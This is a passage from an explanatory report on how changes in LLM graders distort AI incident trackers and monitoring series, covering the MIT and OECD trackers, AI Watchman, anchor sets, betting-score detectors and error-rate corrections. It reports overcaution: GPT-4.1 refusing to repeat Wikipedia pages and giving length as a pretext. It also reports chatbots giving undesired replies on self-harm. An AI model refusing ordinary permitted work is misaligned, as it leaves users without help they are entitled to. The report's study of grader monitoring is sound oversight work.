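Ten incidents are too few to rank the models on this task, because changing one label moves percent agreement by 10 points. They provide even less evidence about the highest risk level. If 4 percent of incidents are "unacceptable", a random sample of 10 would contain none about two-thirds of the time.

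Agreement between the two human reviewers was also low, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on the EU risk levels. The pilot compares the models with the consensus but compares the reviewers with each other, which tends to favour the models, as in the observatory's validation.

To improve results on the EU risk levels, the researchers had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every classification. But the researchers developed and tested the new prompt on the same 10 incidents, so it will probably do worse on others. They plan to set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check later performance.

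Across all the models and prompts, 43 percent of the errors on EU risk levels were too severe and 57 percent too mild. Despite this rough balance, switching models could change the totals. If one model rates incidents too severely and another too mildly, their errors offset each other in the pooled figures, but replacing the first with the second would lower the count of incidents at the more severe risk levels.

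The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to reclassify the whole archive with the updated model and prompt, so the same grader would label the incidents from every year.

### What moved in the tracker's archive

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* reported that the share of incidents at the EU's "unacceptable" risk level had risen every year since 2022 and reached 4 percent in 2025. In a year with 300 incidents, the difference between 3 and 4 percent is three incidents, so a few changed labels could create or remove such a trend.

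The archive's overall figures have changed too. The table compares the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* with a later summary from the same initiative that was online by mid-May 2026.

| | Earlier summary | Later summary |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | 3% | 5% |
| High risk | 35% | 26% |
| Intentionally caused | 51% | About half |
| Harm before deployment | 2% | 2% |

Some older incidents must have lost their "high risk" label, because new incidents alone cannot explain the fall in the "high risk" share. The earlier summary covered about 1,220 incidents, of which about 430 were high risk. For those 430 to make up only 26 percent, the archive would have had to grow to more than 1,560 incidents with no new high-risk ones, even with the most favourable rounding. It held only 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues counted it for their 2026 paper.

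The "unacceptable" share probably changed for the same reason, although the totals do not prove it. These incidents roughly doubled, from about 37 to about 73. If no old labels had changed, around 15 percent of the added incidents would have to be "unacceptable", nearly four times the share reported for 2025.

This relabelling cannot be the one announced in June, because the later summary was already online in May. The cause could be a new model, a new prompt or another change to the software. The later summary credits a classification system built and run by Arcola AI, a company the earlier summary does not name.

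In November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's site still showed no sign of the announced reclassification. It did not name the grading model or mark a break in the series. Its front page, *How is AI harming us?*, stated that a systematic validation study had "not yet been completed" and advised readers to treat trends as indicative.

The site no longer lists the rising "unacceptable" share among its findings. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative timeline, which already credited Arcola AI, still included it, but the version online in November did not. The site gives no reason for the change. Relabelling may have removed the trend, or the editors may have dropped the finding for another reason.

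The old trend is also hard to reconcile with the new overall figure. If 5 percent of the whole archive is "unacceptable" and no year from 2022 to 2025 exceeded 4 percent, the share must have been above 5 percent in some other years. The 4 percent figure more likely came from the older labels.

The tracker's findings on intent look more reliable. The share of incidents caused intentionally stayed near half through the relabelling, and every model in the pilot comfortably exceeded the reviewers' agreement on questions of cause. In the November timeline, the intentional share still rises every year from 2021 to 2025.

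### The OECD monitor's change of method

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor switched from traditional machine learning to language models in November 2024. According to the OECD, GPT-4o mini now reads a summary of each news event and discards events that seem unrelated. GPT-4o then labels the remaining events as incidents, which caused harm, or hazards, which could plausibly cause it.

The models also label each article about an event, and the event takes the most common label. An event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. A new grader could therefore shift many events between incidents and hazards while barely changing the combined total of the two, so the combined total is the safer series to follow.

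The OECD says it is relabelling incidents and hazards from before November 2024 with the new method, but it does not say when it will finish. Its description suggests it is relabelling only the events the old classifier had accepted. That would remove false positives without recovering the cases the old classifier missed.

The table uses an invented example to show how this could create a rise. A month has 30,000 news events, of which 300 are real cases.

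| | Old classifier | New grader on all events | New grader on old flags only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 200 | 270 | 180 |
| Other events flagged | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 190 |

Before the relabelling, the series would show 300 events a month on both sides of the switch. Relabelling would reduce the figure before the switch to 190, so the series would show a 58 percent rise although nothing in the world had changed. Relabelling every event from the original news feed would avoid this problem.

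The monitor's method has probably changed again since November 2024. The OECD now uses OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, to write summaries and merge similar events. Another model or method must have done this work before then. If it merged events more or less readily than o3-mini does, the switch would have changed the count.

News about one event can appear for months, but the monitor merges new articles into an event for only four days, so later ones may become separate entries. This is one reason the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database.

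The switch to GPT-4o could explain a jump around November 2024, but it could not by itself cause a rise during 2025. Any comparison between the two calendar years spans the switch, including the increase from eight to 77 chatbot self-harm matches that Mengesha and colleagues found before removing duplicates and composite stories. Unless the OECD had already relabelled the older entries, the old classifier selected the events for ten months of 2024. The researchers do not mention the change of classifier.

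### When one label decides the result

Mengesha and colleagues also built their own grader, which checks whether each incident in a database matches a question such as how often chatbots encouraged self-harm. By default, it uses Claude 3.5 Haiku at a temperature of 0.1 and labels each incident once. It also estimates how many instances of harm each report describes.

In the AI Incident Database, the tool found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase would have disappeared if a second run had rejected two composite stories, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot characters designed to promote harm.

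The tool's written procedure also requires it to report no trend if either period has fewer than three matches. There were two matches in 2024, so one more positive label would have changed the result from "insufficient evidence" to an increase.

The researchers tested the tool on samples from two questions. Its average kappa with human raters was 0.69 for injuries involving self-driving cars and 0.81 for chatbots and self-harm, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between the humans. But they used one model and one run, and left run-to-run stability and agreement between models to future work. The tool logs the exact model used each time, so a later user could tell when the model had changed.

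Mengesha and colleagues based their estimates of harmful conversations on the following shares of undesired replies, which they derived from OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's default model in each period.

| Period | Approximate share of undesired replies |
|---|---|
| January 2024 to July 2025 | 60% |
| August to September 2025 | 20% |
| October to December 2025 | 8% |

OpenAI published the results for GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-5 together in October 2025, so a change of grader probably doesn't explain the fall. Extending the series would be riskier, because OpenAI has warned that its measurement tools will change. The series also depends on assumptions about use, because OpenAI gave no results for models before GPT-4o, some users chose models other than the default, and replies can get worse in long conversations.

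### How AI Watchman identifies a refusal

AI Watchman tracks which social issues language models refuse to handle. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built it from 421 topics. They took 401 from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched the topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and saved a fixed version of each, so later edits could not affect the results.

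About every two weeks, the system asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page. DeepSeek receives the pages in English and Chinese. The system also sends each page weekly to the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

AI Watchman recognises refusals with a list of phrases instead of a language model. The researchers read each chatbot's responses from its first run and collected phrases such as "I can't repeat" and "beyond my current scope". Any response that contains a listed phrase or error message counts as a refusal. The list always gives the same text the same label, but it can miss refusals that are worded differently, and GPT-5 required an almost entirely new list.

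GPT-5 also often gives a summary or an edited version instead of refusing, and AI Watchman leaves such responses out of the refusal rate. The rate can therefore fall because a model refuses less, or because it refuses in a way the phrase list does not catch. In the second case, the list has become less sensitive even though nobody has edited it.

The measured refusal rate was 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 percent for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues see this as confirming OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses fewer requests. But 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5.2 percent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates would be almost equal, at about 1.2 and 1.1 percent.

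The researchers had reason to count refusals that cited length. They doubted that length was always the real obstacle, because GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of pages that were each longer than one it had refused as too long. They also shortened the pages refused for length, retried them, and counted only the refusals that remained. Even so, the apparent fall depends almost entirely on whether "this text is too long" counts as content moderation.

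### Policy change or noise

AI Watchman tests at most ten pages per topic, so one or two refusals can look like a large change. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent because it refused two pages. GPT-4.1's rate reached 30 percent about a week later. AI Watchman sends each page only once per round, so the researchers reran four pages 100 times each on GPT-4.1 to check whether the rise was noise.

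| Wikipedia page | Result in regular rounds | Explicit refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that abortion-related refusals probably did increase. The reruns make a fluke unlikely, but they measure the refusal probability only after the spike. The page on anti-abortion movements offers some evidence about the earlier period. GPT-4.1 repeated that page in three successive rounds before the spike, which would happen less than 2 percent of the time if its probability of refusing the page had been 75 percent all along.

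Reruns from before the spike would have been a better baseline. Repeating every page 100 times would be too expensive, since one round costs about $55 with GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 with GPT-5. Rerunning only the ten pages on one topic 100 times each would take 1,000 requests, about a quarter as many as a normal round.

Confirming an increase does not establish its cause. OpenAI announced no change of policy on abortion. In the same week, Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing abortion pills, but Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about a connection.

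The evidence for a change on Israel is weaker. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 percent on August 18 to 60 percent on September 1. The August 18 round included only 2,650 of the usual 3,774 items (a page can count under several topics), so the first figure may be based on fewer pages. The researchers do not mention rerunning the Israel pages.

An incomplete round can raise the measured refusal rate even when the model's behaviour barely changes. DeepSeek refused between 2.5 and 2.6 percent of the English items in each full round, but 4.7 percent in a round that covered only 1,480 items. Only seven English pages ever switched between answered and refused, so the higher rate must have come almost entirely from which pages that round happened to include.

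Between the full rounds in late August and on September 1, GPT-4.1's refusals rose from 183 to 194. GPT-5's rose from 29 to 44 between the full rounds in mid-August and on September 2. Over the whole study, 173 pages switched at least once for GPT-4.1 and 62 for GPT-5. If half of them switched between the two rounds compared, run noise would typically change the total by roughly 9 for GPT-4.1 and 6 for GPT-5. GPT-4.1's increase of 11 is therefore unremarkable, while GPT-5's increase of 15 is harder to attribute to noise.

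### When the classifier is the thing being measured

AI Watchman found its largest change in OpenAI's moderation endpoint. An older version, which the researchers dated to July 2024 and could still run, flagged 12 of the 3,774 items. The current version flagged 90 of the same items in June 2025, 7.5 times as many, and flagged 89 or 90 in every full round after that.

This change is a finding for AI Watchman, because it aims to show how companies' moderation systems treat a fixed set of texts. Violence was the reason for 81.5 percent of the flags. The flagged material included biographical text about Joe Biden's family that described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter.

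The same change would be an error for a project that uses the endpoint to count harmful posts. If those posts resembled these Wikipedia pages, switching versions would multiply the count by more than seven, even if the posts themselves stayed the same.

The two uses also call for different readings of the same statistic. Dai and colleagues list 92 pages on which the endpoint gave inconsistent results over time, compared with 62 for GPT-5. Nearly all of the endpoint's inconsistency must come from the replacement of the old version, since the current version's total never changed by more than one flag between full rounds. The higher count therefore doesn't show that the current version is noisier than GPT-5.

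## How can an alarm be traced to the monitored system or to the grader?

An operator can trace an alarm by having the current grader relabel a fixed set of old items alongside the new ones. If the labels on the old items change, the grader has changed. If only the new items look different, the cause is the monitored system, its users or the mix of material. AI Watchman could detect the change in OpenAI's moderation classifier because its saved Wikipedia pages had stayed the same.

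### Anchor sets

An anchor set's items and human labels stay fixed, so changes in live traffic cannot affect it. If the grader's scores on the set shift, something in the grader has changed. "Grader" here means the whole set-up, including the prompt, the client program and the provider's servers, so the shift alone does not show which part changed.

The operator could notice a shift in the grader without human labels by comparing each new score with the old one. The human labels show whether the shift was towards human judgement or away from it.

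Exam boards check human markers in much the same way. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a common practice of mixing expert-scored answers into markers' piles. To compare results across years, boards also have new markers rescore some of the old papers. NCES, the US education statistics agency, wants agreement on those papers to be within 8 percent of its earlier level for two- and three-point questions. A tolerance like this can miss an overall shift towards harsher or more lenient marking, because agreement figures ignore the direction of disagreements.

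Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the choice of old papers to rescore can make both the agreement rate and the usual test for a shift in the average misleading, whether people or software do the scoring. Reweighting the papers corrects the expected values but not necessarily the margins of error.

An unchanged grader can seem to flag less often when it is retested on transcripts chosen because it flagged them before. Suppose an operator picks 100 transcripts that the grader flagged last month, and the grader flags such transcripts with an average probability of 0.9. The same grader would flag only about 90 of them on a second run, which would look like a 10 percent drop. The operator can avoid this by choosing anchor transcripts by their human labels and taking the baseline from a fresh run.

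### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) calculates how often a test comparing two equally good treatments gives a false alarm at the usual 5 percent threshold when researchers repeat it as data accumulate.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

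With unlimited tests, a false alarm is certain. Pocock's remedy is a stricter threshold, about 1 percent for each of ten planned tests. That would suit a project that publishes ten monthly reports and then stops, but an operator who monitors indefinitely cannot fix the number of tests in advance.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

A betting score avoids this problem. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) explains the idea with a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets repeatedly against a hypothesis, here that the grader has not changed. If the hypothesis is true, no strategy can raise the gambler's expected wealth above one dollar, so a large fortune is evidence that the hypothesis is false. Statisticians call the running wealth an e-process. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines the related e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected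 value is at most 1 under the hypothesis.

*Who Drifted* applies a betting method for bounded numbers, set out in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), to the gap between grader and human. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap for one anchor is

g = (grader's score − human score + 1) / 2

This equals 0.5 when the two agree. The baseline q is the average gap over the whole anchor set at the start. To look for a grader that has become harsher, the operator multiplies the betting score after each anchor by

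1 + λ(q − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier anchors. Limiting λ keeps the betting score from going below zero. A second betting score, with the sign reversed, tests for a more lenient grader.

The table shows five invented updates with q = 0.5 and λ = 1.

| Anchor | Human score | Grader's score | Gap g | Multiplier | Betting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 1.00 |
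| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.54 |

The grader was harsher than the human on three of the five anchors, but a score of 1.54 is weak evidence. If the grader marked every anchor 0.1 lower than the baseline gap implies, each anchor would multiply the score by 1.05, and it would take 95 anchors to reach 100. With the largest permitted bet, λ = 2, it would take 49.

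Ville's inequality limits false alarms. If the grader has not changed, the probability that the betting score ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100 dollars. The expected wealth is still at most 1 dollar. If the chance of reaching 100 dollars is p, those cases alone contribute at least 100p, so p is at most 1/100. The limit holds however often anyone checks the score. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) makes the same point about monitoring a deployed model, where the limit holds regardless of when or why monitoring stops.

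*Who Drifted* keeps ten betting scores on the anchors, one for each of two directions in each of the five graded qualities, and raises an alarm when any score reaches 100. Each score has at most a 1 percent chance of reaching 100 by accident, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10 percent.

### Two monitors and a guard window

The full method runs one monitor on live items and another on anchors.

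1. The operator sets aside the anchors and grades them all to establish the baseline.
2. A cheap model scores every live item, and a stronger, more expensive grader scores a random sample. The monitor uses the stronger scores to correct the cheap ones.
3. The main monitor keeps a betting score for each combination of topic and quality. It raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that one of them has fallen more than 0.05 below its usual level.
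4. At regular intervals, such as after every fifth live item, the stronger grader scores one randomly chosen anchor, and the anchor monitor updates its betting scores.
5. A rule compares the times of the two alarms and returns a verdict.

The main monitor treats the stronger grader as correct, so it can raise an alarm when that grader becomes harsher, even if the product is as good as before. The rule therefore allows extra time after a main alarm, called the guard window, for an anchor alarm to occur. The verdict is "none" if neither monitor raises an alarm, "judge" (meaning the grader) if the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or within the guard window after it, and "system" if the main monitor raises an alarm and no anchor alarm has occurred by the time the window closes.

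For example, if the guard window is 300 items and the main alarm comes at item 900, the verdict is "judge" when the anchor alarm comes at item 1,100 and "system" when it comes at item 1,250.

### How well the verdicts worked

*Who Drifted* tests the method on chatbot answers from HelpSteer2 and summaries of Reddit posts from TL;DR, both of which have human ratings. Each run has 1,200 live items, and any change comes at item 300. The main tests use 200 anchors, with one graded after every fifth item, and the stronger grader scores 30 percent of live items.

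The experiments include two real changes to the grader. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaces Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper calls this a version bump, although it also moves to a smaller class of model. The new grader was slightly more lenient, raising average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, the model stays the same but is told to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.23.

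| Test | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Change of model: grader change detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Median delay | 498 items | 555 items |
| Stricter prompt: verdict "judge", guard window 300 | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| Median delay | 370 items | 205 items |
| Fall in product quality only: verdict "system" | 41 of 60 runs | 56 of 60 runs |
| No change: false verdict "judge" | 2 of 60 runs | 2 of 60 runs |

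The method never attributed the effect of the model change to the product, partly because the main monitor checks only for falling quality, so a more lenient grader cannot trigger it. The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution because it also lowers the live scores.

Half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt also had a real fall in product quality. When both the grader and the product change, the rule reports "judge" by design, and the paper counts this as correct. On HelpSteer2, 53 of the 110 correct verdicts came from these runs. An operator who took "judge" to mean that the product was fine would have been wrong in all 53. The verdict means that the live scores are no longer trustworthy, so people still need to check some recent items directly.

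The 60 runs for each condition also use the same items and the same pair of models. Detecting the change in all 60 runs therefore shows that the method reliably catches this version change, but not that it would catch 60 different ones.

The paper compares the betting score with two older methods on the same anchor scores. A rolling z-test compares the average of recent scores with the baseline, here at the 5 percent level after every anchor. The paper describes this as standard industry practice. A Page–Hinkley detector adds up departures from the usual level and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, which was set using 60 separate streams with no change. The table gives the HelpSteer2 results.

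| Method | False alarms without a change | Detected change of model | Detected stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting score | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The z-test raised an alarm in all 60 runs with a change, but 16 of those alarms came before the change. The betting score's 97 percent probably differs from the earlier 60 of 60 because this comparison leaves out such early alarms. Page–Hinkley did better on TL;DR, where it detected the model change in 40 percent of runs and the stricter prompt in all of them.

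All the experiments reuse stored scores, so they do not test run noise. In them, an unchanged grader always gives an anchor the same score, which makes the baseline exact, whereas a real grader's baseline would be an estimate. If repeated scores for one anchor had a standard deviation of 0.06, the standard deviation of the average over 200 anchors would be about 0.004. Over a very long series, a betting score could turn even this small error into a false alarm. Averaging several baseline runs would reduce the risk.

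The main set-up costs about 64 percent as much as having the stronger grader score every live item. The cheap model accounts for 12.5 percentage points, the sample of live items for 30 and the anchors for 20. A version costing 21 percent missed most falls in product quality. These figures include the cost of model calls but not of paying people to label the anchors.

### Why the anchors must respond first

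If the main monitor reacts to a changed grader much faster than the anchors do, the operator gets the wrong verdict. In one test, an artificial change lowered the grader's scores by 0.25, and the guard window was 50 items. With 50 anchors and one graded after every twentieth live item, the HelpSteer2 verdict was "system" in 48 of 60 runs, although only the grader had changed. With 200 anchors and one graded after every fifth live item, the typical delay before the anchor alarm fell from 420 items to 120, and the verdict was never "system".

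Grading more live items can make this problem worse, because the main monitor then receives more of the changed grader's scores. In tests of the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2, with the anchor schedule fixed, the rate of wrong "system" verdicts rose from 7 to 33 percent as the share of live items graded rose from 10 to 30 percent.

A wider guard window can reduce wrong verdicts without grading more anchors per item. On HelpSteer2, widening it from 50 items to 300 cut the wrong verdicts under the stricter prompt from 29 to 10 out of 120. However, the operator then has to wait for 300 more items before accepting that the product is at fault.

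A project that grades in monthly batches can avoid most of this race by regrading the anchors before grading the new items, and again at the end in case the grader changed partway through. It can also compare each anchor with its own earlier score, as in Sunkavalli's paired check on essays. This removes most of the variation between items, which would delay detection if the monitor compared every anchor with an overall average.

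Betting scores can also respond slowly in a series that runs for years. If losing bets have reduced a score to 0.1 before the grader changes, the score must grow a thousandfold to reach 100. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) addresses this with methods that keep starting new bets. One version resets the score to 1 before the next bet whenever it has fallen below 1.

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but an e-detector restarts, so it instead limits how often false alarms occur. With the alarm line at 1,000, an unchanged grader will go at least 1,000 observations on average before a false alarm, or at least ten months for a project that grades 100 anchors a month.

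### What anchors can miss

A "system" verdict means only that live scores have fallen and the anchors do not explain the fall. The product may have got worse, or users may have brought new material on which the same grader makes more mistakes. An anchor set from 2025 with only chatbot conversations would not reveal that a grader misreads reports about agents deleting files. *Who Drifted* also combines anchors from all topics, so it has less power to detect a change in the grader that affects only one topic.

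Fresh human labels can reveal errors on new material. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes how Netflix has at least three people label each item in a weekly sample. The grader triggers an alert if its agreement with the majority label falls more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's. It passed every check during a five-week trial, so the trial does not show how quickly the rule would detect a real problem. Reviewers found faults that the agreement figures did not reveal, such as comparisons of stand-up comedy specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural settings.

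People can label only a limited number of items each week. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of true labels with many model-generated ones while limiting false alarms. An operator could use the same method to monitor a grader's error rate on live items.

Anchor labels can also become outdated. If a project changes its definition of self-harm content, the old human labels are no longer correct, and a grader that correctly follows the new definition will appear to have drifted. *Who Drifted* therefore recommends periodically relabelling the anchors to the current standard, but leaves open how best to do this. Anchors may also end up in a new model's training data. The model could then reproduce their human labels while grading unfamiliar material differently, and the anchor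 monitor would miss the change. Keeping the labels private reduces this risk but does not remove it if the provider can retain the texts.

Replacing old anchors can also introduce error. If the grader changes just before the operator sets a baseline for the new anchors, the baseline will already include the change, so comparing later grades with it won't reveal the change. The operator should therefore grade the old and new sets together before retiring the old one.

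### Anchors for rare safety events

*Who Drifted* monitors quality scores, which a new grader may change slightly on many items. A safety grader that labels items "harmful" or "harmless" gives most ordinary conversations the same label before and after the grader changes, so the change shows up only in the few conversations it newly flags or newly misses.

If the grader's false-positive rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, a rare harm can appear to have almost doubled. A random set of 200 harmless anchors has a 67 percent chance (0.998²⁰⁰) of including none of the extra 0.2 percent of harmless cases that the grader now flags. Regrading the same 200 won't help if the grader labels them consistently. With 1,500 different anchors, the chance of missing all such cases falls to 5 percent.

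Gathering enough evidence for an alarm takes even more anchors. A suitable bet triples the betting score whenever the grader flags a harmless anchor and multiplies it by 0.998 otherwise. This bet is fair at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, because the average multiplier is 0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × 0.998, which is almost exactly 1. At a rate of 0.3 percent, the score would typically take about 3,500 anchors to reach 100.

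A random anchor set would also contain too few harmful cases. If 0.2 percent of conversations are harmful, 200 anchors would include fewer than one on average. Netflix deliberately built its initial test set so that about 54 percent of the cases were failures, although failures were far rarer among the texts its system generated. A safety project should likewise add harmful cases and keep a separate betting score for them. Otherwise, if a grader began to miss more harmful items and flag more harmless ones, the two errors could offset each other and leave the average gap unchanged.

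An operator can detect a change in the grader with fewer anchors by using harmless items that resemble harm, such as dark jokes, news reports and violent fiction, because graders more often flag these by mistake. Numerical scores also help. If a new grader version raises a borderline item's average score from 4 to 4.6, the operator can detect the shift before the item crosses a threshold of 5. Neither approach directly shows how much the change has affected the published count, because these anchors are not typical of live traffic. The main monitor must also test for a rise in harm rather than a fall in quality.

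Regrading thousands of anchors every week may be too expensive, but a much cheaper check can show when to do it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a hosted model the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly because of rounding, so the method compares averages over many requests. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

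Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints, which are addresses where a provider serves a particular model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so outsiders cannot tell what happened.

A suspected change does not show that any safety labels have changed, and the check cannot detect an edit to the operator's own grading prompt. It also requires token probabilities, which only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned. OpenAI's newest models do not return them while reasoning is on, so operators who use those models as reasoning graders have to rely on regular regrading.

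## How can counts be corrected and joined across graders?

When an anchor alarm shows that the grader has changed, the counts before and after the change are no longer comparable. An operator with enough human labels can estimate the true rate behind each count. If the old items still exist, the new grader can label them again. Otherwise, the operator can have both graders label the same sample and use the results to join the two series.

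### Working backwards from the flagged rate

In the earlier flagged-rate formula, p = f + (s − f) × t, p is the flagged rate, t the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives the true rate:

t = (p − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The subtraction removes the flags that would appear even if every item were harmless, and the division makes up for the cases the grader misses.

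In an earlier example, the true rate held steady at 0.2 percent and the grader had a sensitivity of 80 percent. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, which raised the flagged rate from 0.26 to 0.46 percent. The table shows the results of the correction using the old and new error rates.

| | Before the change | After the change | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.26% | 0.46% | 1.8-fold |
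| Correction with fresh error rates | 0.20% | 0.20% | None |
| Correction with the old error rates | 0.20% | 0.45% | 2.25-fold |

Correcting with out-of-date error rates is worse here than not correcting. The correction removes the old false positives from both periods, so the same 0.2 points of new false positives are larger relative to the reduced baseline. Dividing by s − f, which is about 0.8, also increases them to 0.25 points.

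Fiedler points out that an operator who replaces a grader can estimate the new one's error rates without new human labels by running it on items that people have already labelled. This takes only computing time, but the items must still resemble current traffic.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. A prompted grader labels a sample of posts every day. Pinterest publishes the uncorrected rate while the grader's errors are small. It switches to the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate, or when the gap between grader and human labels approaches the smallest change the series is meant to detect.

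In the example above, the false-positive rate was already 38 percent of the flagged rate before the grader changed, so Pinterest's rule would have required a correction from the start. Starting the correction partway through would lower the series from 0.26 to 0.20 percent in one month, so the operator would have to revise the earlier months too. Dobi and colleagues revise the affected days when they confirm the grader was biased.

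### Wide intervals and negative rates

A corrected rate is less certain than the raw flagged rate, because the operator has to estimate s and f from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of items the grader labelled, m₀ the number of non-cases with human labels and m₁ the number of cases with human labels. Suppose the grader in the example labels 100,000 conversations before the change, and the operator has 200 labelled cases.

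| Labelled non-cases | Estimate with 95 percent margin |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20% ± 0.25 |
| 15,000 | 0.20% ± 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.20% ± 0.05 |

Even with 15,000 labelled non-cases, uncertainty about the false-positive rate accounts for about 70 percent of the variance, while uncertainty about sensitivity accounts for only 3 percent. Dobi and colleagues therefore plan their labelling around the number of non-cases they need.

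Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a labelling budget between cases and non-cases. For this grader, the rule gives about 27 non-cases per case, but it assumes a sensitivity close to 100 percent, so it is only approximate here. They suggest first labelling a small pilot set, such as ten items of each type, to get rough error rates. That would not work for a rare harm, because ten non-cases will almost never include a false positive when the false positive rate is one in a thousand.

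The correction can also give an impossible answer when there are few labels. If the operator has 1,000 labelled non-cases, the grader will wrongly flag about one of them on average, but it could easily flag none or three by chance.

| False flags among 1,000 non-cases | Estimated false-positive rate | Corrected true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.32% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.07% |
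| 3 | 0.3% | −0.05% |

About 8 percent of the time, the operator would see three or more false flags and so get a negative rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem in a test of whether AI recommendation systems name items that exist in a catalogue. The correction gave plausible rates of 44.4 to 65.4 percent for Amazon products. For films from the MovieLens collection, the grader's specificity was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

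Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0 and 1, which is reasonable for a single estimate. But in a monthly series, replacing every negative estimate with zero would raise the average, because it removes errors in only one direction. An operator who wants to fit a trend should keep the negative values and publish them with their intervals.

No correction can help when the grader flags nothing, because there are no flags to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions over several turns of conversation. On one dataset with real defects, the check reported none, so the formula cannot estimate how many it missed. When a check with such low sensitivity does flag something, the correction can be very large. A reported defect rate of 10 percent would imply a true rate of 29 to 56 percent.

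### Sharing one calibration between two systems

Operators often measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for every system they monitor. Fiedler's paper, from May 2026, shows that this can bias a comparison even when the grader itself never changes. The error in the corrected rate is

[t × (s − s′) + (1 − t) × (f − f′)] / (s′ − f′)

where s′ and f′ are the error rates the operator assumed, and s and f are the real ones for the system being graded. The division makes the error larger when the grader is poor. If s′ − f′ is 0.2, a mistake of one point in the false-positive rate can shift the corrected rate by up to five points.

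In the biology test described earlier, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen but scored lower than Qwen under Mistral Large's labels. Fiedler corrected both results using error rates measured on Qwen's answers.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
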